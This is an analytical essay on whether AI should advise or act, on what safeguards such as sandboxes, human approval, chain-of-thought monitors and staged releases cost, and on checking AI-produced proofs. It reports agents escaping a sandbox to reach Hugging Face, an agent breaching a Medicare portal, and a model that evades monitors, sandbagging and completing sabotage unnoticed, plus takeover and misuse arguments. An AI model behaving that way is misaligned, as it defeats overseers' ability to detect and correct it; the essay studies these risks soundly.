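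Barak and Edelman compare two ways of running a company. An AI adviser suggests decisions and explains them in terms people can follow, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive instead chooses the strategy, which may resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that can be explained only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The company benefits only if it keeps following the strategy, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such elaborate plans work outside games, and they expect a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to be able to compete with one run by an AI. Researchers have since begun to explore this comparison with small AI-run businesses.

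Chaos makes elaborate plans less reliable, but a firm can also win by making slightly better decisions every week. If it grows 1 per cent more than an equally large rival each week, it will be about 13 times the rival's size after five years, even if nobody planned more than a week ahead. A human-led firm with equally good advisers can have the same advantage, provided its leaders don't reject good advice or decide too slowly. Barak and Edelman's conclusion therefore depends on what the human adds to the decision and on how predictable the world is.

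### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman cite the army entrance tests of Swedish men as evidence that leadership depends less on fast information processing. The average score on these tests is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
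| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Chief executives of large firms score lower than doctors but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability these scores measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, which they don't.

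This is weak evidence for the claim about AI. Among the chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, as one would expect if ability mattered more in decisions that affect more people. The pattern may only reflect how large firms recruit, but it gives no reason to think that ability stops helping.

A trait can also matter a lot for success even if successful people are only modestly above average in it. Suppose that success as a mayor depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including test ability, stamina and charm, and that mayors are two standard deviations above average on the total. If the traits follow bell curves, mayors will average 2/√10, or about 0.63 standard deviations, above the mean on each. That is close to the Swedish mayors' result of 0.6. Yet test ability helps a candidate in this example as much as any other trait, and a candidate with far more of it would have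 a large advantage. The table also compares people only with one another, so it can't show what happens far outside the human range.

### Why operators may prefer agents

Gwern expects agents to displace tools because people want the result itself. Directions, for example, are only a substitute for getting a traveller to the destination. Human approval also limits speed. If it takes up half the time of each trade, even infinitely fast software can at most double the pace.

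In chess, the human members of human-computer teams lost their value. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but players later let it suggest moves and chose among them. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The human players now mainly prepare openings. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that no major advanced chess tournament seems to have taken place since the chess program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner would be superfluous. They could answer that chess, unlike business, has fixed rules and a clear winner, but many tasks that people want to delegate have these features too.

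Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within 1 per cent of the possible range. Testing doses at random takes roughly 100 tests, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes about seven. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and reached professional standard, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool.

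Gwern's argument is about capability, and it defines action broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine or which example to study next. Neither choice lets the network act in the outside world. AlphaGo's practice games also took place inside a computer. In the toxicity example, the AI can propose each dose and the chemist can run the test, so the tool needs seven tests, the same as the agent. An adviser loses this kind of gain only when learning requires more experiments in the outside world than people can carry out or approve.

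The boundary between advising and acting may still weaken as people use a tool. Gwern argues that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them, and that they may lose the skill to check at all. Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, can make traffic worse in an area by sending too many drivers down the same side street. Each driver is free to refuse the advice, but the software in effect directs traffic when enough of them follow it.

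### Advice that people have to trust

Barak and Edelman expect people to keep up with better advice because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. This works well for a proof or a scientific theory but less well for a business strategy, because the explanation may be too large for anyone to follow, as their own comparison with the queen sacrifice shows. A board can insist on strategies it understands, but it then gives up any extra gains from those it doesn't.

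A tool also selects what goes into its summary. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that the summary may omit a drawback that matters to people or make the plan sound as attractive as possible. In the suffering example, the tool might describe killing everyone as a permanent end to pain at a modest cost, and the user would have to notice what was missing.

Drexler proposes a way to remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose an adviser has a plan that is worth 100 to its client if she adopts it and nothing if she rejects it. She has a 50 per cent chance of adopting it if the adviser describes it honestly and a 90 per cent chance if the adviser exaggerates.

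- If training scores the adviser on the expected result, honesty is worth 50 and exaggeration 90.
- If training scores it on the plan's value once adopted, both descriptions are worth 100, so exaggeration brings no benefit.

The same change stops the adviser from offering a worse plan because it is easier to sell. A plan worth 60 with a 95 per cent chance of adoption scores 57 under the first method, which is more than the honest version of the better plan scores. Under the second method, it scores 60 and the better plan scores 100.

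The remedy works only if developers use it, and Drexler fears that competition will favour advice that appeals to users over advice that helps them. Training on users' ratings creates a similar pressure, because people may rate an answer highly for being persuasive. *Engineering the future*, the online version of Aguirre's chapter on tool AI at Keep The Future Human, lists personalised persuasion and manipulation among the significant threats that would remain under his rule. It suggests assistants with a duty to put their users' interests above their provider's. But even an honest adviser can overlook a harmful side effect, so its plans still need a separate check.

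### The argument after the 2026 incidents

Reinforcement learning had very limited success outside games and other simple settings when Barak and Edelman wrote, but developers have since used it to train agents for long computer tasks. The obstacle Barak and Edelman described is real, but its size depends heavily on the error rate. If the chance of a dead end falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step, the share of attempts that get through 1,000 steps without one rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 37 per cent. Models trained on human text also start with many of the skills they need. Barak and Edelman attributed AlphaZero's success partly to restarting from the same position, which they thought impossible in the real world. Developers can do this with computer tasks, however, and a great deal of valuable work takes place on computers.

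The Hugging Face attack also casts doubt on Barak and Edelman's example of the AI programmer. Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn. This resembles accepting a low score now for a later benefit, which Barak and Edelman thought a system trained on separate tasks would not do. The benefit went partly to other agents and the episode lasted days, so it is far from a plan to take over the world. But it shows that training on separate tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue only its current task.

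Barak and Edelman's claim about long-term strategy has held up better. They expected AI to excel at hacking, a technical skill with results that are easy to score, and none of the 2026 incidents shows an AI outplanning people over several years. But an agent can do serious damage with a plan that lasts only hours, so this is limited reassurance for an operator.

Limiting the agent's final output to advice would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent was gathering information for a report, which would itself have been advice. The operator would also have had to limit what the agent could do while preparing the report, for example by giving it a fixed collection of documents. That would have kept the agent away from the portal, but it would also have kept it from finding any new figures missing from the collection.

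### Which gains survive

AI that only advises would best preserve the gains from results that people can judge and use at their own pace, such as mathematical proofs, engineering designs and proposals for new drugs. Aguirre claims that tool AI could provide almost everything people want from general AI, though he admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. He counts narrow systems that act by themselves, such as self-driving cars, as tool AI, so a rule that allowed only advice would preserve less.

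AI that only advises may also deliver much of the benefit for strategy. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that leaders usually have time to choose among them. They can also approve a long-term strategy that includes fast responses, as the United States has done with its plans for nuclear retaliation. However, if an AI system decides when to trigger those responses, people have delegated the most dangerous decision. Limiting AI to advice also rules out strategies that work but that nobody can explain to the person in charge.

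Advice can't preserve gains that depend on acting faster than a person can decide. Drexler accepts that missile defence and high-speed trading will favour direct AI control. Advice also can't preserve the gains from relieving people of work. Most of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion comes from machines that do the work themselves, and if an AI only explains how to build a house, a person still has to build it. Aguirre's rule would recover part of this gain by allowing a robot that only lays bricks, but it would exclude a highly capable general agent that could take over the whole building firm.

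## What do safeguards cost?

Some gains require letting the AI act rather than only advise, so operators who want them have to rely on safeguards to limit the harm if it acts badly. Safeguards cost money, slow work down, block some requests and remove some functions. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their own, so figures on these drawbacks are scarce too.

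### Limits on what an agent can touch

An operator can keep an agent away from important systems and limit its resources and permissions. Bengio and colleagues point out that a customer-service chatbot cannot rent computers to run copies of itself, but an agent with a cloud computing account might be able to.

Such limits reduce the harm from a misaligned goal, an ordinary fault or a malicious user, and the operator doesn't have to know which to expect. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary faults would remain a danger even if researchers solved alignment. They advise operators to consider every action that a resource makes possible, including those nobody intends. An agent may need an email account to send invoices, but it could also use that account to reset passwords for other services.

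The strictest limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent can't directly affect the outside world. Bengio and colleagues rate sandboxing as effective, but a sandboxed agent can't do work that requires acting outside the sandbox. It can write a software update, for instance, but someone else has to install it. The isolation can also fail, as it did in July when agents reached Hugging Face. Stix and colleagues add that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions.

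Stricter isolation can also delay a developer's own work. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring its strictest security for all work involving its Astra models, because they might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Many training and testing jobs had to stop until OpenAI moved them to the new environments. The company gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

### Human approval

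Human approval is most useful for irreversible actions. Bengio and colleagues consider human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses but often impractical elsewhere, such as in a chat service with millions of users.

If a person reviews every action an AI agent takes, the time required rises with the number of actions. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. An agent that takes 200 actions a day requires 100 minutes of review, and one that takes 2,000 requires almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time reviewers can provide. If only 20 of those 2,000 actions are hard to reverse, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each of them and let the rest proceed without review, which would again take 100 minutes. But somebody has to sort the actions correctly beforehand, and a series of small, reversible steps can still add up to serious harm.

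Reviewers also tend to approve too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated results and discount evidence against them. According to Bengio and colleagues, people may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own. Making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract this bias, but it takes time that the operator hoped to save. If an operator allows only 30 seconds per approval, reviewers may therefore approve results without properly checking them.

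### Monitoring and readable reasoning

Automated monitoring scales better. A program or a second AI model watches the agent and raises an alarm or stops it. It can examine the user's requests, the agent's actions, the model's internal computations, or its chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. Bengio and colleagues describe such monitors as versatile and often effective, though people who try to defeat them sometimes succeed. Filters need extra computing power, and cutting off suspicious users can hinder legitimate safety research.

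OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company monitors every external use of the model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but doesn't give a figure.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning detect misbehaviour less reliably in OpenAI's Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so the problem may be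 largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A year earlier, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a fall in flags can mean either that the model behaves better or that the monitor catches less. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 per cent of cases, giving 80 flags. If the newer model gets 40 flags, it misbehaved 50 times if the monitor still catches 80 per cent, but 100 times if the monitor now catches only 40 per cent. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, so the share of cases caught may have fallen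 much less than this in ordinary use. Still, it is hard to tell better behaviour from weaker monitoring, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable may also mean giving up efficiency. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which the model repeats some of its internal computation instead of writing out every step. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, told OpenAI's chief scientist that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might", and called for an industry-wide standard. Without one, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable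 may give up efficiency that its competitors keep.

Developers cannot simply train a model to write acceptable reasoning. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to produce a harmless-looking chain of thought can learn to mislead, which makes its reasoning useless for monitoring.

### Withheld functions and releases

A developer can also release a system in stages, starting with a small group, to look for faults and signs of misuse while few people are affected. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first released it to selected customers and, according to an Axios report from September, planned to limit the full cyber functions to a small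 group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk.

These restrictions affect defenders as well as attackers. An engineer looking for holes in her own company's network needs much the same capabilities as a criminal trying to break in. If she isn't one of the approved testers, she has to use a weaker tool while the holes stay open.

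Safeguards can block fewer harmless requests as methods improve. In OpenAI's own assessment, Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This doesn't show that the engineer can get the functions OpenAI has withheld.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public lost the benefits of that model for at most two months, since people were using GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. That is a small loss if the later model is safer, but the timing alone doesn't show that it is.

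Staged access works only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and the release can't be undone. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best models with public weights were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a company that withholds a dangerous function gives defenders perhaps a year to prepare before something similar becomes available without restrictions.

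### Safety cases

Aguirre would let developers use structured arguments called safety cases to escape strict liability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" there means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

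Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. Its safety case might claim that the agent can't lose more than $10,000 in a day. The evidence could be that the bank enforces this limit, that the agent has no authority to change it, and that an employee reviews the payments every morning. A critic can challenge each point separately, for example by asking who reviews the payments when the employee is on holiday.

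This argument relies on the bank, so it holds even if the agent misbehaves. An argument that relies on the agent's good behaviour in tests is weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may not carry over to real use. A safety case that relies on monitoring the chain of thought is weaker for Astra than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

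The main burdens of safeguards are expert time and delay. OpenAI now requires its models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally, and any such requirement delays the work that depends on the model. A safety case also covers only a stated context. If a company wants its payments agent to negotiate with suppliers as well, it needs a new safety argument, which makes a general system less convenient.

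### Cheap to do, expensive to check

All these safeguards require somebody to check whether the AI did what people wanted. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this checking, rather than intelligence, will limit what an economy can gain from AI. Their model compares two costs for each task.

- The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power and knowledge. It falls as computing grows.
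- The cost to verify is *wt*/*S*. Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and *S* is the checker's experience.

The delay *t* may be milliseconds for an error in a program's code and years for an investment in a young company. A long delay is a burden even if the checker does little during it, because somebody remains responsible for the result throughout. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting.

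A firm automates a task if that costs less than paying a person, and it checks the result if the check fits its budget for checking. This gives four zones, which Catalini and colleagues call the safe industrial zone (cheap to automate and affordable to check), the runaway risk zone (cheap to automate but too expensive to check), the human artisan zone (expensive to automate but affordable to check) and the pure tacit zone (expensive to automate and too expensive to check).

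In this invented example, a person charges 100 for each task and a firm will spend up to 30 on a check. Computing power then grows tenfold.

| Task | Cost to automate now | Cost to automate later | Cost to check | Zone now | Zone later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices | 20 | 2 | 5 | Safe industrial | Safe industrial |
| Design a machine part | 400 | 40 | 20 | Human artisan | Safe industrial |
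| Write a large program | 80 | 8 | 150 | Runaway risk | Runaway risk |
| Choose a five-year strategy | 900 | 90 | 500 | Pure tacit | Runaway risk |

At first, one task in four is cheap to do but too expensive to check, and after computing grows, two in four are. The firm may automate these tasks anyway, because the results initially look good. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a program that passes all its tests but contains a weakness that nobody notices until something triggers it.

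The number of tasks the firm can safely automate also doubles in the table, from one to two. In the model, cheaper computing never reduces this number as long as the cost of checking stays the same. The amount of well-checked work can therefore shrink, as the paper warns it may, only if the cost of checking rises.

### The training of future checkers

Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen, because people learn to check work by doing that work themselves. A junior programmer who fixes routine faults for years learns what a serious one looks like. If AI takes over the routine work, the firm saves her salary but loses the expert she would have become. They call this the "missing junior loop".

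In the simplified version of the model, experience settles at (*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ)/*d*, where *T*ₘ is the share of time that people spend on routine work, *T*ₛ is the share they spend practising on simulated tasks, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend 40 per cent of their time on routine work and 10 per cent on practice, and experience fades by 10 per cent a year, it settles at 5. If automation then cuts routine work to 10 per cent, experience falls towards 2, and every check eventually costs two and a half times as much.

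For the machine part in the table, the cost of a check would rise from 20 to 50, above the budget of 30. But experience fades slowly, so the cost would take about eight years to pass 30. Until then, the firm would see only the savings. To prevent the decline, it would have to raise practice from 10 to 40 per cent of people's time, which means paying them for work that produces nothing to sell.

Experienced staff face a related problem, the "codifier's curse". Each time an expert corrects an AI system, she creates data that developers can use to train the system to work without her. One expert could refuse, but another would probably take the job, so experts as a group help automate their own work.

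The early evidence is consistent with the first of these claims but doesn't establish it. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment has fallen among younger workers since late 2022 but held steady or risen among older ones. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on total employment. Firms may have cut junior hiring for other reasons too, and nobody has yet followed these younger workers long enough to learn whether they will be worse at checking AI in ten years. The drop in clinicians' unaided tumour detection suggests that experts can also lose skill while still working.

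AI may also help trainees learn faster by giving them hundreds of realistic simulated cases in the time a workplace would take to produce a few. Catalini and colleagues recommend this, but note that it can only bring people up to the limit of existing knowledge. If somebody can simulate a task perfectly, AI can probably do it too.

### AI that checks AI

When human checkers become expensive, firms will be tempted to use AI instead. In the model, the cost of an AI check falls with the price of computing, just as the cost of the work does. Catalini and colleagues call this apparent solution an illusion, because the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it may share blind spots. If both learned from similar data, the checker is likely to accept the other's plausible mistakes.

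Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks and 200 of them go wrong. A checker that misses 10 per cent of failures lets 20 through. If a second checker also misses 10 per cent, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only 2 failures remain. If it misses the same failures as the first, all 20 remain, and the firm has paid for a second checker and wrongly believes it is safer.

Defence in depth means combining several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. A bank's payment limit and an AI monitor probably fail for different reasons, so together they offer much more protection than either alone. Two monitors built on the same model may miss the same things and so offer little more protection than one.

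Catalini and colleagues represent shared blind spots with a penalty, which they assume is much greater than 1 but don't measure. Its real value probably varies widely. There is no reason to expect proof-checking software to make the same mistakes as a language model, and a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning and records has information that a checker of the final result lacks. Astra's ability to evade OpenAI's monitors shows that AI checks can fail under pressure, but it doesn't show that shared training causes them to fail.

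### How far the model can be trusted

Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given. In practice, each would affect the others. If customers stop buying unchecked work, firms will spend more on checking. If checkers become scarce and well paid, more people will train for the job. Better tools can also shorten the time it takes to find out whether work is correct, as automated tests already do for much software. So the cost of checking need not stay high, although for tasks such as a five-year strategy it seems unlikely to fall as fast as the cost of computing.

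Higher wages for scarce experts could also make checking more expensive. Catalini and colleagues consider the case in which pay rises faster than experience. If a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Taken literally, their formula for this case also makes checking cheaper when experience declines, which contradicts the missing junior loop. The two are consistent only if experts earn more because they are scarce, which the simplified model leaves out.

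The model's measure of danger can also mislead. Its "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the table, both shares are at first 50 per cent, so the gap is zero, even though the large program is already in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and identify the size of that zone as the real source of risk, but they still use the gap to predict how alignment changes. Their formula for the level at which alignment settles is *T*/(*T* + *ηg*), where *T* is the share of human time spent on oversight, *g* is the gap and *η* is how strongly the gap causes drift. With a gap of zero, the formula predicts perfect alignment in the long run, even though a quarter of the tasks go unchecked.

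It is also unclear why a model's alignment should decay if nobody retrains it. Decay is more plausible when developers train new models on unchecked results, since errors can then pass from one model to the next.

Finally, in the model, unchecked AI work adds nothing to useful output and may consume resources. But an agent that succeeds 98 per cent of the time produces a lot of value even without checks, so it would be better to estimate how much value a check adds.

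### Who pays for a check?

Suppose a task earns a firm 100 but fails 2 per cent of the time, and each failure causes a loss of 2,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 2,000 = 40, so the unchecked task is still worth 60 to society. A check that catches 90 per cent of failures prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × 40 = 36, so society should be willing to pay up to 36 for it.

Now suppose that the firm bears only a tenth of the loss. This could happen because the harm is spread over people who never sue, or because the firm would go bankrupt before it paid the rest. The check then saves the firm only 3.6. If it costs 10, society and the firm reach opposite conclusions:

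| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 10 − 4 = 86 |
| Value to the firm | 100 − 4 = 96 | 100 − 10 − 0.4 = 89.6 |

The firm skips the check and earns 6.4 more, while society loses 26. Even a careful, well-informed firm could make this choice. The firm would pay for the check only if it had to bear at least 10/36, or about 28 per cent, of the loss.

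False alarms make the disagreement worse. If the check also blocks 5 per cent of the good results, each of which would have earned 100, it costs another 0.98 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.9. Society would still value the check at about 31, but the firm would lose 4.9 in blocked work to save 3.6, so it would refuse the check even if it were free. This may be partly why developers try so hard to reduce unnecessary refusals.

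Better targeting can make checks worthwhile for the firm as well as for society. Suppose a fifth of the tasks account for 80 per cent of the failures and the firm can identify those tasks. They fail 8 per cent of the time, so checking one is worth 144 to society and 14.4 to the firm. If we ignore false alarms, the firm will now voluntarily pay 10 for each check. Society gains about 27 per task, averaged over all tasks, which is slightly more than from checking everything because the firm no longer spends money on checks that rarely find anything.

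In the same example, an AI check that catches only half the failures is worth up to 20 to society. It helps if the firm would otherwise check nothing, but it does harm if the firm uses it to replace a human check worth 36 and saves less than the difference in value.

Catalini and colleagues add that a company that checks an agent thoroughly bears the whole cost, even though its competitors may be able to use the tools and knowledge that result. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked will also choose the cheaper kind, which drives careful sellers out of the market. They recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and records that auditors can inspect, all of which would make firms bear more of the losses they cause. In the example, raising the firm's share of the loss from a tenth to a third is enough to make it buy the check, which is then worth 12 to it. But liability can't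 recover a loss that nobody can trace to a firm, or one larger than the firm and its insurer can pay.

### Obedience and misuse

Better alignment may reduce the need for these checks, but an AI that reliably does what its operator intends will also do so for an operator who intends harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe this as a dilemma. They consider an AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, which is more than general AI requires. Such an AI may seize power to pursue its own goals if it is misaligned, and the people who direct it could use it to seize power if it is aligned. A group with the only such AI could dominate everyone else, and if many groups had one, any of them might try to.

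Alignment could make misuse easier because a would-be dictator needs a system that carries out his plans dependably. An AI that pursued other goals would be as useless to him as to anyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, therefore plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Some critics doubt that misalignment is dangerous enough to create a dilemma. One objection is that an AI would usually do better to pursue its goal directly than to seize power first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system could do both, and that seizing power might take it little effort. Another objection is that training may produce a collection of habits instead of a single overriding goal. They answer that such a system would probably still be able to plan, and that training could favour power-seeking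 habits too if they were useful. They consider their argument credible but not proven, and think settling the matter would take extensive evidence.

Even if the dilemma is real, leaving an AI partly disobedient would be a poor defence against most misuse. A criminal can often try many times and needs to succeed only once. If a system complies with 10 per cent of his requests, he has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. An honest business could hardly use a system that failed nine times out of ten. Unreliability protects better against a plan that depends on thousands of steps going right, such as running a dictatorship, but it would also ruin most legitimate projects of that size.

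Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the trade-off is avoidable in principle, because alignment methods could be designed not to increase the risk of misuse. Developers already train models to refuse some requests no matter who makes them. OpenAI reports that Astra resists attempts to get around these refusals much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Bengio and colleagues describe a contest in which attackers keep finding new methods, and one project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Refusals also don't prevent misuse by the developer, which decides what the model will refuse and could train a version that refuses nothing.

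Safeguards outside the model avoid part of the trade-off. A payment limit at the bank stops a theft whether the idea came from the agent or from an employee misusing it, and it doesn't make the agent more useful to the thief. However, the limit doesn't stop a malicious operator who can raise it. For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung particularly emphasize good governance, alongside more robust models and outside controls. For the most capable systems, good governance would mean that no person or company could remove the safeguards alone.

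## Can science gain from AI and keep checking its results?

How much scientists have to trust an AI depends on how they can check its results. A computer can check a formal proof. A prediction about a protein needs a laboratory test, and only an expert can judge whether an open-ended research project has answered its question. Each of these checks is slower and less certain than the one before, and AI output keeps growing. Some results are also dangerous even when they are correct, because they help attackers or make AI more capable.

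### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. A mathematician writes the theorem and its definitions in this language, and then she or an AI writes the proof. Lean's small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on the author's skill or honesty, so the mathematician can accept a proof from an AI she doesn't trust. She only has to make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step left out.

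She also has to read the theorem, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what she meant. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its software never lets a balance fall below zero. If a programmer defines balances as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0. The theorem then holds for any software, even software that allows overdrafts, so a proof that Lean accepts is no evidence that the bank's software prevents them.

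An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can also correct an error along the way, so Lean may accept the translation even though the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in its Lean version, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as approval of the written proof would have learned a false factorisation.

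The same thing seems to have happened on a much larger scale in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest counterpart in Lean requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

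Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore have much more confidence in the theorem than in the paper that explains it. That matters if they want to use the method on other problems, since they would learn it from the paper.

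Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. A mathematician can still compare the statement of one theorem with its Lean version, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

Lean helps check results only if somebody uses it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Some of the claims are major. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked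 Out* reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had produced the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would receive "an instant Fields Medal".

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

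Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. If the 42 per cent applies to the 372 families, about 216 of them have no formal proof. If an expert needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take one person more than eight years. Each check would take about 27 times as long as the three hours the model took.

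Mathematicians also have to decide which results deserve their attention. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other mathematicians could not follow the text at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

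OpenAI has handled smaller releases more carefully. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included solutions to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, OpenAI staff helped write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks that in October, too, OpenAI should have published the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have delayed the unverified results, but mathematicians would have lost little, since they can't safely build on those results until somebody has checked them.

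Secrecy makes checking even harder. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is withholding it until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. At ten pages a day, one reading would take 115 days. Until OpenAI releases the proof, other scientists cannot check or use it.

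### Predictions that need a laboratory

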